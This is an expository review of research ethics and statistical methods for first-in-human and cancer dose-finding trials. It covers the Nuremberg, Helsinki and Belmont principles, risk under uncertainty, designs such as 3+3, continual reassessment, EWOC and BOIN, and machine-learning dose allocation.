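| Weighing risk and benefit | Risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem | Weigh the probability and size of harms and benefits, with special weight for the participant | The importance of the aim must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants |
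| Monitoring and stopping | The scientist must be ready to stop if injury, disability or death seems likely | Participants may withdraw at any time | Monitor continuously and reassess if risks outweigh benefits; the committee can suspend the study |

### When nobody can state the probability of harm

The Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment if there is "an a priori reason to believe" that it will kill or disable someone. Taken literally, this allows an investigator who knows nothing about a drug to test it, since he has no such reason. The Declaration of Helsinki largely fixes this by forbidding researchers to begin unless they are confident that they have adequately assessed the risks and can manage them. But the assessment covers predictable risks, and no one had predicted the harm to volunteers in the Rennes drug trial.

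The Belmont commission accepted that reviewers would seldom have numbers, but it still wanted investigators to explain how they had estimated a risk, especially if the estimate was only a word such as "small". A committee also needs to know how uncertain a risk estimate is, as an example from the Royal Statistical Society shows.

Jones is certain that a drug harms 0.9 percent of the people who take it. Smith thinks it probably harms only 1 in 1,000, but sees a 1 percent chance that it harms 8 in 10. Weighted by their probabilities, Smith's two possibilities also average 0.9 percent, so the first volunteer faces the same risk on either view. If that volunteer is harmed, Jones still puts the next person's risk at 0.9 percent, while Smith now puts it at 71 percent.

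Smith therefore has much more reason than Jones to be cautious about the order of dosing. Suppose investigators run 1,000 trials like this with six people each. If they dose all six at once, both Smith and Jones expect 54 injuries. If they dose one person first and stop after an injury, Jones's figure barely changes, but Smith's falls to 22. The Society also concluded that if more laboratory work could settle Smith's doubt without human subjects, the investigators have a moral obligation to do it first.

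The Society could not say how much risk is acceptable and called for public debate. It also showed that a limit on each volunteer's risk is easy to evade. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a drug's estimated risk is 1 in 5,000. Recruiting a second volunteer and giving one of the two a placebo at random reduces each volunteer's risk to 1 in 10,000, but the expected number of injuries stays the same. The Society therefore wanted committees to judge a trial by its expected number of serious side effects, and volunteers to receive an estimate of their own risk.

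### Consent to an unknown risk

Informed consent usually means that people know the risks they are accepting, but in a first trial they can know at most how little anyone understands those risks. The Belmont Report suggests telling people what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. This may be considerably more than a patient would want to know, because the volunteer does not need the procedure for their care and perhaps nobody fully understands it.

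The Royal Statistical Society borrowed a standard from insurance, "utmost good faith", under which neither party may hold back relevant information. Volunteers should see the whole design of the trial, and the only thing withheld should be whether they personally receive drug or placebo. As far as the Society knew, nobody had explicitly told the London volunteers that only two of the eight would get placebo. But honesty is not enough, because a sponsor that made no effort to find out more could disclose everything it knows and still tell volunteers very little.

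Volunteers can meaningfully consent to an unknown risk if they learn what evidence exists, what is missing and what staff will do if something goes wrong. Smith and Jones would have to write different information sheets, even though both would give the same figure, 0.9 percent. The Declaration guarantees volunteers the right to withdraw at any time, but this protects them less than it seems to, since they cannot withdraw from a drug already in the bloodstream.

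*Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* (Fisher, Monahan and Walker, 2019) reports interviews with 178 healthy volunteers about how they judge risk. The volunteers considered the dose, the type of trial, the medical procedures, the pay and how far they trusted the clinic. Some of these are reasonable guides, but even a well-run clinic can be wrong about the risk of a new compound.

### Healthy volunteers and patients with no other treatment

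Healthy volunteers cannot gain health benefits from the drug. The British regulator's medical assessor still called their benefit-to-risk ratio in the London trial "favourable", which makes sense only if benefits to other people count. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* argues that the investigator's main role in such trials is scientific rather than therapeutic. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* describes the goal as inducing harm, since investigators want to find out which side effects a drug causes.

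Patients who have run out of treatments may benefit from a trial, and investigators expose them to far greater risks. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 phase I cancer trials involving 4,604 children. The treatment shrank or cleared the cancer in about 10 percent of the children, and drug-related side effects killed about 2 percent. The response rate was 28 percent for blood cancers but only 3 percent for solid tumours, so a family told only the overall rate would greatly overestimate the chance that a child's solid tumour would respond.

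The same risk can be acceptable for a patient and unacceptable for a healthy volunteer, even though the volunteer is freer to refuse. The Belmont Report lists the very sick among the groups that need protection, because illness can make people dependent and easy to manipulate. Money can influence healthy volunteers, and the report warns against excessive rewards, but it also states that the point where undue influence begins cannot be defined precisely. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, interviews and surveys suggest that volunteers have other motives too, such as curiosity or helping science, and that most consider the risks carefully.

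### The safety record of healthy-volunteer studies

According to the same review, 11,028 healthy volunteers received a study drug at Pfizer's dedicated test sites between 2004 and 2011. They had 34 serious adverse events (0.31 percent), and none died or had a life-threatening complication. The review also cites a British survey of more than 8,000 volunteers, published in 1989, in which 0.04 percent had a potentially life-threatening event. Penn Today's *Serious Adverse Events Rare* adds that half of the serious events at Pfizer had no link to the drugs or procedures (one volunteer had dengue fever, for instance), which leaves about one related event for every 650 people.

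More recent data are similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* (Barton, Cohen and Bush, 2024) covers 65 trials at a research unit in Leeds between 2016 and 2021. The 3,194 participants, nearly all healthy, reported 5,051 adverse events, of which 90 percent were mild and 0.4 percent severe. Fifteen events were serious. First-in-human trials had fewer adverse events than the others, perhaps because their doses start very low.

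These figures show that the typical trial is safe, but they are weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even with no deaths among 11,028 people, the 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is about 1 in 3,700. More than 100,000 healthy people join such trials each year, so a rate that high would mean about 27 deaths annually. The true number is surely much lower, because so many deaths would hardly go unnoticed, but the Pfizer data alone cannot rule out that rate. An average over many drugs also does not show whether the next drug is the one Smith fears.

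The counts may also be too low. McManus and Fisher (2018), in *To Report or Not to Report*, interviewed 131 American volunteers out of concern that people hide symptoms because reporting them can end their participation. A headache or a moment of blurred vision is easier to hide than an event that needs hospital treatment, and it may be the only warning before the next dose increase.

### Whether the first participants carry an unfair share

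On Smith's assumptions, the first volunteer has a 0.9 percent risk. If that volunteer is unharmed, the estimate for the second falls to 0.26 percent, but only because the first took the risk. In a trial with rising doses, later participants have this advantage at every new dose, so the people most exposed are the first to take each dose, not simply those who enrol earliest. Future patients benefit even more and bear none of the trial's risk.

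Someone has to be the first to face an unknown risk, and an informed adult who agrees to do so suffers no obvious injustice. The fairness problem is more about who volunteers. The Belmont Report describes how poor hospital patients once served as research subjects while private patients received most of the benefits. Payment can recreate this pattern if it attracts mainly people who need the money and could not later afford the drug being tested. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki states that researchers should consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed, but it gives no formula.

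Some volunteers also go first in many trials. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research* notes that little is known about the cumulative risk, and that ethics committees miss this risk because they review one study at a time. At the Pfizer rate of one related serious event per 650 people, a volunteer who joins 20 trials has about a 3 percent chance of at least one such event, if the risks are independent.

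One answer would be to pay volunteers more for riskier places. The Royal Statistical Society thought such a market might develop if volunteers saw explicit risk estimates, but made no recommendation about it. However, high pay for dangerous trials most strongly tempts people with the least money. Compensation after an injury avoids this problem. The Declaration requires it, along with treatment, and the Society wanted every volunteer insured. An insurer would also have its own reason to check the sponsor's risk estimate.

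### The harm done by too much caution

The Belmont commission saw that a complete ban on risk would defeat its own purpose, because "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful". Without research, doctors may go on using accepted treatments that are in fact dangerous. The Royal Statistical Society thought, without calculating a figure, that very small doses, increased in very small steps, could bring the risk close to zero but would take several extra years for each drug. It doubted that the public wanted this. Some newspapers that condemned haste after the London trial had also criticized Britain's health assessors for being slow to recommend the breast cancer drug Herceptin. Caution can also leave patients with doses too low to help them, a particular concern in cancer trials.

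This argument is very strong if we simply count lives. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and has a 10 percent chance of reaching patients, a two-week delay leads to about four deaths on average. On Smith's assumptions, dosing one person first prevents about 0.03 injuries per trial. By this count, investigators should drop almost any safeguard that delays a promising drug.

The Declaration rules out that reasoning, because the aims of research may never take precedence over the rights and interests of the participants. The Belmont Report is less absolute and sometimes allows other people's interests to justify a risk, provided that researchers protect the participants' rights. In practice, a two-week wait early in a years-long development programme need not delay the final approval by two weeks, and a disaster can hold up a useful drug for much longer, as happened with TGN1412.

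The case against caution is therefore convincing for measures that cause years of delay and prevent few injuries, but weak for a short wait between volunteers. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, similarly warned in its *Expert Scientific Group on phase I clinical trials* (2006) that over-regulation could stifle new medicines, but considered small test doses and intervals between volunteers essential for very novel biological drugs.

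### When an algorithm proposes the next test

The 2024 Declaration does not explicitly address artificial intelligence. In *The Declaration of Helsinki Must Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Armitage (2025) proposes new principles to correct this omission. The Declaration's general provisions still cover an algorithm that chooses doses. Physicians and other researchers remain responsible for protecting participants, so they cannot pass that duty to the software or its supplier.

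Approval is harder than for an ordinary trial. In Britain, a sponsor sends one combined application to an ethics committee and the medicines regulator, according to the Health Research Authority's *Phase 1 clinical trials*. A conventional protocol lists the planned doses, but with safe Bayesian optimization the reviewers see only a rule for choosing each dose from earlier results. They therefore need to approve everything that determines the choice: the seed set, the safety measurement and its threshold, the model's assumptions about smoothness, the largest permitted step and an absolute cap. The Declaration forbids changes to a protocol without the committee's approval. Changing the length scale after a surprising reading would need new approval, but giving a dose chosen by the approved rule would not.

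The committee can also ask the researchers to run the algorithm on simulated patients, including some whose responses violate its assumptions. A drug that is harmless in single doses but accumulates over five days would be a good test.

Participants, researchers and the committee must all be able to stop the trial. The Nuremberg Code requires the scientist in charge to use "good faith, superior skill and careful judgement". A confidence bound cannot replace these, because the model behind it uses only what someone has measured. If a protocol lets the physician refuse or lower a proposed dose but never exceed it, the physician's judgment can only make the dosing more cautious.

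Whether a committee can accept "safe with probability 1 − δ" depends first on what counts as unsafe. Take a trial of 30 people with δ = 5 percent for the whole series. If a violation means any serious adverse event, the permitted risk is close to the 4.5 percent chance of at least one event among 30 people, based on the Pfizer record of one related event per 650 people. If it means a life-threatening reaction, 5 percent is about four times the risk inferred from the 1989 survey. If it means a small, reversible change in a blood test, few committees would object.

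The figure also doesn't measure how many people a failure would harm. If the confidence bounds are wrong, the algorithm might injure one person or all 30, so the expected number of injuries could be as high as 1.5. Treating people one at a time, waiting long enough between them and stopping after the first violation reduces that number to at most 0.05.

The bound δ is valid only if the model's assumptions are correct. If the committee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are wrong, the probability of a violation could be as high as 14.5 percent. For a device with a long record in similar patients, reviewers can check the assumptions against past results. A new molecule has no such record, so a committee could reasonably accept the guarantee as one safeguard among several, but not as its estimate of the risk. Volunteers would need to know that δ depends on these assumptions. They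 would also need an estimate of their own risk, since δ describes the trial as a whole.

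## Cancer trials: raising the dose without knowing the toxic level

Most first trials of cancer drugs enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers, usually people with advanced cancer who have run out of standard treatments. Investigators expect some of them to have serious side effects. They have traditionally assumed that a higher dose attacks the tumour more strongly but also does more harm, so a dose that harms nobody is probably too weak to help. Investigators are therefore willing to accept a dose that causes severe reactions in some patients, as George, Wadsworth and Mozgunov explain in *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* (2026).

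These trials look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose probability of dose-limiting toxicity does not exceed a chosen target. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, write that the target can be fairly high if the toxicity is reversible but must be low if it is life-threatening. They set it at one in three for the drug R115777 and one in five for another drug. The dose search uses only toxicity because side effects usually show within a treatment cycle of three to six weeks, while tumour shrinkage or longer survival takes months or years to observe.

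In the formal problem, g(x) is the probability that a patient taking dose x avoids a dose-limiting toxicity. A trial violates the safety constraint when it gives a dose whose probability of toxicity is above the target, so one patient's bad reaction is not in itself a violation. Nobody can observe a dose's probability of toxicity directly. Each patient supplies one yes-or-no result, and a typical trial has only a few dozen patients.

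### The 3+3 rule

Investigators fix a series of increasing doses before the trial and treat three patients at the lowest. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients take the next dose. If one has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more patients take the same dose, and the investigators move up only if none of these three has one. If two or more patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, escalation stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

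Let p be the true probability of toxicity at the current dose. All three patients escape it with probability (1 − p)³. Exactly one has it with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three then all escape it with probability (1 − p)³. The chance of moving up is therefore

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True probability of toxicity | Chance of moving to the next dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
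| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

If a dose severely harms half of the people who take it, one trial in six still moves on to a higher dose. The rule can also stop a trial much too early. If the first five doses each have a 10 percent probability of toxicity, only 61 percent of trials get past all five.

The rule does not let investigators choose a target toxicity rate. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, put the rate it aims at in practice at about 20 percent, so investigators who would accept 30 percent will tend to select too low a dose. The final choice also depends on very few patients. If one of six patients has a toxicity at the selected dose, the true rate could still be as high as 58 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized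 Oncology Trials*, considers these small groups the main reason the rule is likely to select doses that cause severe toxicity.

The 3+3 rule nevertheless remains the mainstream method, according to *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025). Clinicians can follow it without a computer, while methods that update a statistical model after each group of patients can seem like a black box to them.

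### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990. It fits one curve to the results from all doses, so patients at dose 1 still influence the decision about dose 4. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated, the probability of toxicity at dose i is

qᵢ = pᵢ^exp(a)

where pᵢ is a guess made before the trial and a is the only unknown. Before any data arrive, a has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

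Suppose there are five doses with guessed toxicity rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and the target is 30 percent. If a = 0, the guesses are correct. If a = −0.5, every dose is more toxic than expected, and the rate for dose 3 is 38 percent instead of 20. If a = 0.5, the rate for dose 3 is 7 percent.

Three patients have taken dose 1 and three have taken dose 2, all without a dose-limiting toxicity. Now one of the three patients at dose 3 has one. Apart from a constant factor, the probability of all these results for a given value of a is

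(1 − q₁)³ (1 − q₂)³ q₃ (1 − q₃)²

This equals 0.080 if a = 0, but 0.006 if a = −1 and 0.012 if a = 1. The results are therefore evidence against the drug being far more or far less toxic than expected. Multiplying by the prior probability of each a and averaging over all values of a gives new estimates for every dose.

| Dose | Guess before the trial | Estimate before the third group | Estimate after the third group |
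|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% | 47% |

The method picks the dose with an estimated toxicity risk closest to 30 percent, so the next patients take dose 4. Before the third group was treated, the estimate closest to 30 percent was for dose 5, but those patients took dose 3 because investigators normally forbid skipping untested doses. The toxicity lowered the method's choice from dose 5 to dose 4, even though the dose given to patients rises from 3 to 4.

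Some protocols add a rule that overrides the model. In *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* (Daniells, Jaki and colleagues, 2025), the dose cannot go up if one of the three patients in the latest group had a dose-limiting toxicity.

### Escalation with overdose control

The continual reassessment method treats an estimated toxicity risk 5 percentage points above the target as no worse than one 5 points below it. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998, is more cautious about overdoses. After each result, the model calculates the probability that each dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient receives the highest dose for which this probability is no more than a limit α, often 25 percent.

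Applied to the curve in the example, this rule gives a different answer. The probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is 20 percent for dose 3 and 43 percent for dose 4, so the next patients stay at dose 3. (The original method uses a curve with two unknowns, the maximum tolerated dose itself and the probability of toxicity at the starting dose.)

The limit α also determines how much worse the rule treats an overdose than an underdose. Suppose that each unit of dose above the maximum tolerated dose carries a penalty of 1 − α, and each unit below it carries a penalty of α. A slight increase in dose raises the penalty by 1 − α per unit if the dose is already too high, and lowers it by α per unit if the dose is too low. These effects balance when the probability of being too high is α, so the rule selects the dose with the lowest expected penalty. An overdose counts three times as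 much as an equally large underdose at α = 25 percent, and 19 times as much at 5 percent.

If the uncertainty about the maximum tolerated dose is roughly normal, a 25 percent limit on the probability of exceeding it puts the chosen dose 0.67 standard deviations below the best estimate. This margin is much smaller than the two or three standard deviations common in safe Bayesian optimization. Caution in a cancer trial may mean giving a dying patient a dose that does nothing, while in engineering it means some loss of performance during the tests.

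Tighiouart and Rogatko often started with a low α and raised it as the uncertainty shrank. In the R115777 trial, which began in 1999, α rose from 30 to 50 percent. The method controlled each step according to the model but did not locate the limit at all precisely. After 33 patients, the recommended dose was 328 mg/m², and the 95 percent interval for the maximum tolerated dose still ran from 160 to 536 mg/m².

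When a trial offers only fixed doses, the calculated dose usually falls between two of them. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) describes rounding down, which favours safety, and rounding to the nearest dose, which explores the range better. Rounding up can break the method's limit on overdose risk.

The control also depends on the model accounting for important differences between patients. Tighiouart and Rogatko tested ABR-217620, an engineered protein, in 39 patients and adjusted each dose to the patient's level of an antibody that might neutralize the drug. The target rate of dose-limiting toxicity was 20 percent, and the observed rate was only 15 percent. But the protocol had been widened from lung cancer to include pancreatic and kidney cancer, and the model ignored the type of cancer. Four of the 11 kidney patients had a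 dose-limiting toxicity, compared with two of the other 28. Tighiouart and Rogatko concluded that the kidney patients had been overdosed and the others underdosed. The evidence is only suggestive, since a true rate of 20 percent would produce at least four cases among 11 patients about 16 percent of the time, and their interval for the effect of cancer type included zero.

In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a proposal to use escalation with overdose control and imposed accelerated titration instead, according to Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*. Accelerated titration treats one patient per dose until the first toxicity, then switches to the 3+3 rule. Rogatko and colleagues found that it performed worse than the rejected method in simulations. They had helped to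 develop that method, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' results also favor it. On a steep toxicity curve, accelerated titration overdosed 43 percent of patients, compared with 12 percent for escalation with overdose control. Other trials have used the method. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes one that tested the lung cancer drug ceritinib with a 25 percent limit.

### Interval designs such as BOIN

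Investigators using an interval design do most of the statistical calculations before the trial. In the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), they choose a target toxicity rate, and a formula converts it into two boundaries that minimize the probability of a wrong dosing decision. For a target of 30 percent, the boundaries are 23.6 and 35.9 percent. If the observed toxicity rate at the current dose is at or below the lower boundary, the next group takes a higher dose. If it is at or above the upper boundary, the next group takes a lower dose. Otherwise, the dose stays the same.

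Clinicians can therefore work from a small table. With three patients at a dose, they move up after no toxicities and down after two. With six, they move up after at most one and down after three. Two toxicities in six patients would end escalation under the 3+3 rule, but under BOIN another group takes the same dose. At the end of the trial, a separate calculation uses the results from all doses to select the maximum tolerated dose. Wakayama and colleagues replaced the usual calculation with a fitted curve, which improved the selection by about 6 percent on average in simulations.

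### Overdosed and underdosed patients in simulations

In a real trial nobody learns the true maximum tolerated dose, so statisticians compare designs on simulated patients. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave every design a target toxicity rate of about 20 percent, which was the true rate at dose 3. The true rates at doses 2, 3 and 4 were 4, 20 and 71 percent on the steep dose-toxicity curve, and 9, 20 and 34 percent on the shallow one.

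| Design | Steep: correct dose found | Steep: patients underdosed | Steep: patients overdosed | Shallow: correct dose found | Shallow: patients underdosed | Shallow: patients overdosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68% | 50% | 18% | 37% | 50% | 24% |
| Continual reassessment | 76% | 44% | 9% | 54% | 50% | 16% |
| Escalation with overdose control | 70% | 40% | 12% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| BOIN | 72% | 50% | 9% | 40% | 58% | 13% |

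The 3+3 rule did worst at finding the correct dose on both curves, partly because its trials enrolled fewer patients, with a median of 12 to 15 compared with up to 21 for the others. All the designs did worse on the shallow curve, but a mistake there matters less because the neighbouring doses are closer to the target.

On the shallow curve, BOIN and escalation with overdose control found the correct dose equally often, but that measure alone does not show that they erred in opposite directions. BOIN underdosed 58 percent of patients and overdosed 13 percent, while escalation with overdose control underdosed 24 percent and overdosed 36 percent.

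Surprisingly, the design with explicit overdose control overdosed the most patients on the shallow curve. In other simulations that Tighiouart and Rogatko cite, it overdosed fewer patients than continual reassessment did. The ranking probably depends on the prior, the limit α and how α changes during the trial. The method limits the estimated probability of an overdose, and with so few patients that estimate can stay wrong for most of the trial.

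Daniells and colleagues, for example, tried limits from 25 to 45 percent on the probability that a dose's toxicity rate exceeds 30 percent. With a stricter limit, the trial selects overly toxic doses less often, but it also selects the correct dose less often. They chose 40 percent, well above the 25 percent that earlier work had found to be safe, because it was part of the combination of settings that best found the right dose across seven scenarios.

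### What the assumption of rising toxicity buys

All these designs assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. If dose 3 is too toxic, investigators can rule out doses 4 and 5 without giving them to anyone, and if dose 3 is acceptable, so are doses 1 and 2. For nine doses, the assumption reduces the number of ways to divide them into acceptable and unacceptable ones from 2⁹ = 512 to ten.

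Assuming that toxicity never decreases as the dose rises also makes the estimates more stable. Suppose two of six patients have a toxicity at dose 2 but only one of six at dose 3. The observed rates, 33 and 17 percent, contradict the assumption. A simple correction pools the two groups and estimates 25 percent for both doses. Wakayama and colleagues' fitted curve also uses results from doses with many patients to help estimate toxicity at doses with few.

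The assumption sets no upper limit on how fast toxicity can rise, so good results at dose 3 do not guarantee that dose 4 is safe. On the steep curve, moving from dose 3 to dose 4 raises the toxicity rate from 20 to 71 percent. To decide whether to raise the dose, investigators still need a model, small dose increases or a willingness to take the risk.

Combinations of drugs, unlike doses of a single drug, can be only partly ordered by toxicity in advance. Raising the dose of one drug while keeping the other fixed should not reduce toxicity, but nobody knows beforehand whether a high dose of drug A with a low dose of drug B is more toxic than the reverse. With three doses of each drug, the nine combinations can be divided into acceptable and unacceptable ones in 20 ways, twice as many as for nine doses of a single drug. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of patients.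 *SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists a real trial that had 20 combinations to search with 50 patients.

If none of the planned dose combinations has a toxicity close to the target, even a perfect search will fail. George and colleagues therefore propose adding doses during the trial. Their method calculates the most likely boundary between combinations above and below the target. If one boundary becomes probable enough, toxicity probably jumps sharply across it, so investigators add doses halfway between those on either side.

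Drug combinations are easier to test when part of the ordering of doses by toxicity is known. Daniells and colleagues designed their method for a current Cancer Research UK trial that tests the drug HTL0039732 alone and with a fixed dose of an established immunotherapy. They assume that adding the immunotherapy can't make a given dose less toxic, so at least three patients must take a dose alone before anyone takes it in combination. In simulations, their model selected overly toxic doses less than half as often as two competing methods.

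Late toxicity causes a different problem, because the doses may be ordered correctly while the observed toxicity rates are too low. Suppose a dose causes serious toxicity in 30 percent of patients over 12 weeks, spread evenly, but the trial counts only the first four weeks. The investigators would see a rate of about 10 percent, and the probability of raising the dose under the 3+3 rule would be 91 percent instead of 49 percent. The delayed liver failures caused by the hepatitis drug fialuridine would have occurred after such a window ended.

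Waiting longer before each decision would slow the trial and delay treatment for new patients. Tighiouart and Rogatko acknowledge that their method does not use the time at which toxicity appears. Extensions of the continual reassessment method give partial weight to patients still under observation, so a patient who is halfway through the observation period without a toxicity might count as half a patient. This helps only if the period is long enough for the harm to appear.

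### From the maximum tolerated dose to the optimal dose

Even a correctly estimated maximum tolerated dose can be the wrong dose for treatment. Thall gives the example of ponatinib, a drug for certain leukaemias. Its first trial used a 3+3 rule and selected 45 mg a day, which later proved unsafe. Doctors now start at 45 mg but reduce the dose to 15 mg once a genetic marker of the leukaemia falls to 1 percent or less. The trial could not have found this schedule because it chose the dose by short-term toxicity, not by how much drug a patient still needed after responding.

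A better estimate of toxicity would not solve this. With a target of 25 percent, the continual reassessment method ranks a dose with 40 percent toxicity above one with 5 percent, because 40 is closer to 25. Thall points out that this makes sense only if the more toxic dose is also more effective. If no patient responds at any dose, a trial guided by toxicity alone will still recommend a dose. Thall also cites onartuzumab, a lung cancer antibody for which a 3+3 trial selected a dose with a low response rate.

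Tuberculosis research provides an example of a benefit that stops rising with dose. *An evaluation of designs for Phase I/IIa dose-finding studies in Tuberculosis* (Serra, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the drug BTZ-043 that used a toxicity model to guide dose escalation. All doses up to 1,750 mg proved safe. But exposure to the drug did not increase at doses above 1,000 mg, and 2,000 mg did not obviously kill more bacteria. The investigators therefore took 250, 500 and 1,000 mg into the next stage.

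The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to move cancer trials from the maximum tolerated dose towards the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm. Newer cancer drugs often act on a specific target, and their benefit may level off while side effects accumulate over many cycles. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, summarizes the agency's non-binding dosage guidance of August 2024. The guidance recommends measuring drug levels and biological effects early, following side effects beyond the usual short period, and randomly assigning patients to several doses to compare the doses fairly.

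Such comparisons need more patients than traditional dose finding. If 20 patients take each of two doses and the true response rate is 40 percent for both, the observed difference has a 95 percent margin of error of about 30 percentage points. A trial of that size could identify a useless dose but could not show that a lower dose works nearly as well. Thall thinks small randomized trials are still worthwhile, and that they are ethical if they have rules for stopping overly toxic doses and there is no compelling reason to assume that toxicity or benefit must rise with dose.

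In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine prior information with trial data, as all the model-based designs above do. Mukherjee calls it a historic advance but finds its advice on cancer dose finding unbalanced. The draft describes continual reassessment, BOIN and other methods for finding the maximum tolerated dose, but it mentions designs that weigh benefit against toxicity without explaining how sponsors should evaluate them. Mukherjee wants the final version to base the evaluation of dose-finding designs on how often they select the best dose and how many patients they overdose, rather than on the false-positive rate, which matters in later trials. The draft is not binding and may still change.

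The guidance could matter because few trials use these methods. Lopez-Rey, Carot-Sans and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials*, found 640 Bayesian trials among 84,850 cancer trials registered between 2004 and 2024, or 0.75 percent. About half of the 640 used Bayesian analysis for dose finding, and one American hospital, MD Anderson, sponsored a third of them. Most cancer trials do not look for a dose, so the Bayesian share among dose-finding trials must be higher.

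### Machine-learning methods with safety constraints

Machine-learning researchers have often treated dose finding as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown results. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) criticizes earlier bandit studies for not explicitly limiting toxicity during the trial, and adds such a limit. *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2020) also divides a fixed number of patients among groups that may need different doses.

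SDF-Bayes, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues, searches for the combination of doses of two drugs whose toxicity rate is closest to a target. For each patient, it identifies the combination most likely to be near that rate. It uses that combination only if the expected toxicity over the whole trial stays within an allowance, and otherwise chooses the most promising one from a more conservative set. In simulated trials of 60 patients with a target of 30 percent, the requirement was at least a 95 percent probability that no more than 35 percent of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity.

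This allows up to 21 toxicities. Even if every patient took a combination exactly at the target, chance would produce more than 21 in about 16 percent of trials, so the algorithm has to give some patients combinations below the target. SDF-Bayes met the constraint in all five sets of 5,000 simulated trials and made fewer wrong recommendations than the established method. Without its cautious step, it exceeded 21 toxicities in 41 percent of trials in one set and in 15 percent of those modelled on a real trial.

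SDF-Bayes constrains only average toxicity over the trial, so it is not a form of safe Bayesian optimization, which must keep every test safe. A few patients can receive very toxic doses if others receive mild ones. Averaging across groups has the same weakness. When Lee and colleagues combined two groups with different tolerances into one population, the trial as a whole exceeded its allowance in only 0.4 percent of runs, but the more sensitive group exceeded it in 73 percent.

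Another approach gets more information from each patient by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a graded toxicity score, so that a near miss counts as a warning. Lee (2026) did this in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*. The method builds a flexible curve from many small decision trees, requires it to rise with dose, and applies escalation with overdose control at a 5 percent limit. Lee compared two versions of the method with three simpler curves in simulated trials of 45 patients. When the true curve bent sharply, the tree methods missed the maximum tolerated dose by 3 percent, compared with 10 percent for the simpler curves, and caused about half as many toxicities. When the true curve was a straight line, a straight-line model was more accurate.

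Changing the model could not compensate for dose steps that were too small. In Lee's simulations the dose started at 6 and could rise by at most 3.5 from one group of three patients to the next. Thirty patients allow nine increases, so the dose cannot go above 37.5. If the maximum tolerated dose is 50, the final estimate will be at least 25 percent too low, even if no patient has any toxicity. The reachable set therefore depends on the number of patients as well as on the safety rules.

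None of these machine-learning methods appears to have chosen doses in a real trial. Lee's survey describes tests on simulated patients and existing data sets, including insulin dosing for simulated people with diabetes and a benchmark for the blood thinner warfarin. Older statistical algorithms have guided real dosing, such as escalation with overdose control in the R115777 and ceritinib trials. They have few unknowns, and investigators can calculate before the trial which dose would follow each early result. Before a trial could use the more flexible machine-learning methods, someone would have to show a committee that the algorithm still chooses sensible doses when the first three patients react in ways its designers did not expect.

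## Spinal cord and brain stimulation: searching for settings on a patient

Physicians who treat people with implanted electrodes also have to find a helpful setting without knowing where the harmful ones begin. Unlike cancer investigators, they can test the same patient hundreds of times. A test may last less than a second, the muscles respond at once, and any discomfort usually stops when the current does. This may be why safe Bayesian optimization has already been used to choose settings for real patients in this field.

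There are too many settings to try them all, and some are dangerous. Each contact of a 16-contact spinal array can be positive, negative or off, which gives 3¹⁶, or 43 million, patterns before anyone chooses a current. At one test a minute, trying every pattern would take 82 years. In deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other disorders through electrodes inside the brain, the newest electrodes allow 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰ configurations, according to *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, warn that slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger seizures or disturb movement and thinking, and that sensitivity differs from patient to patient.

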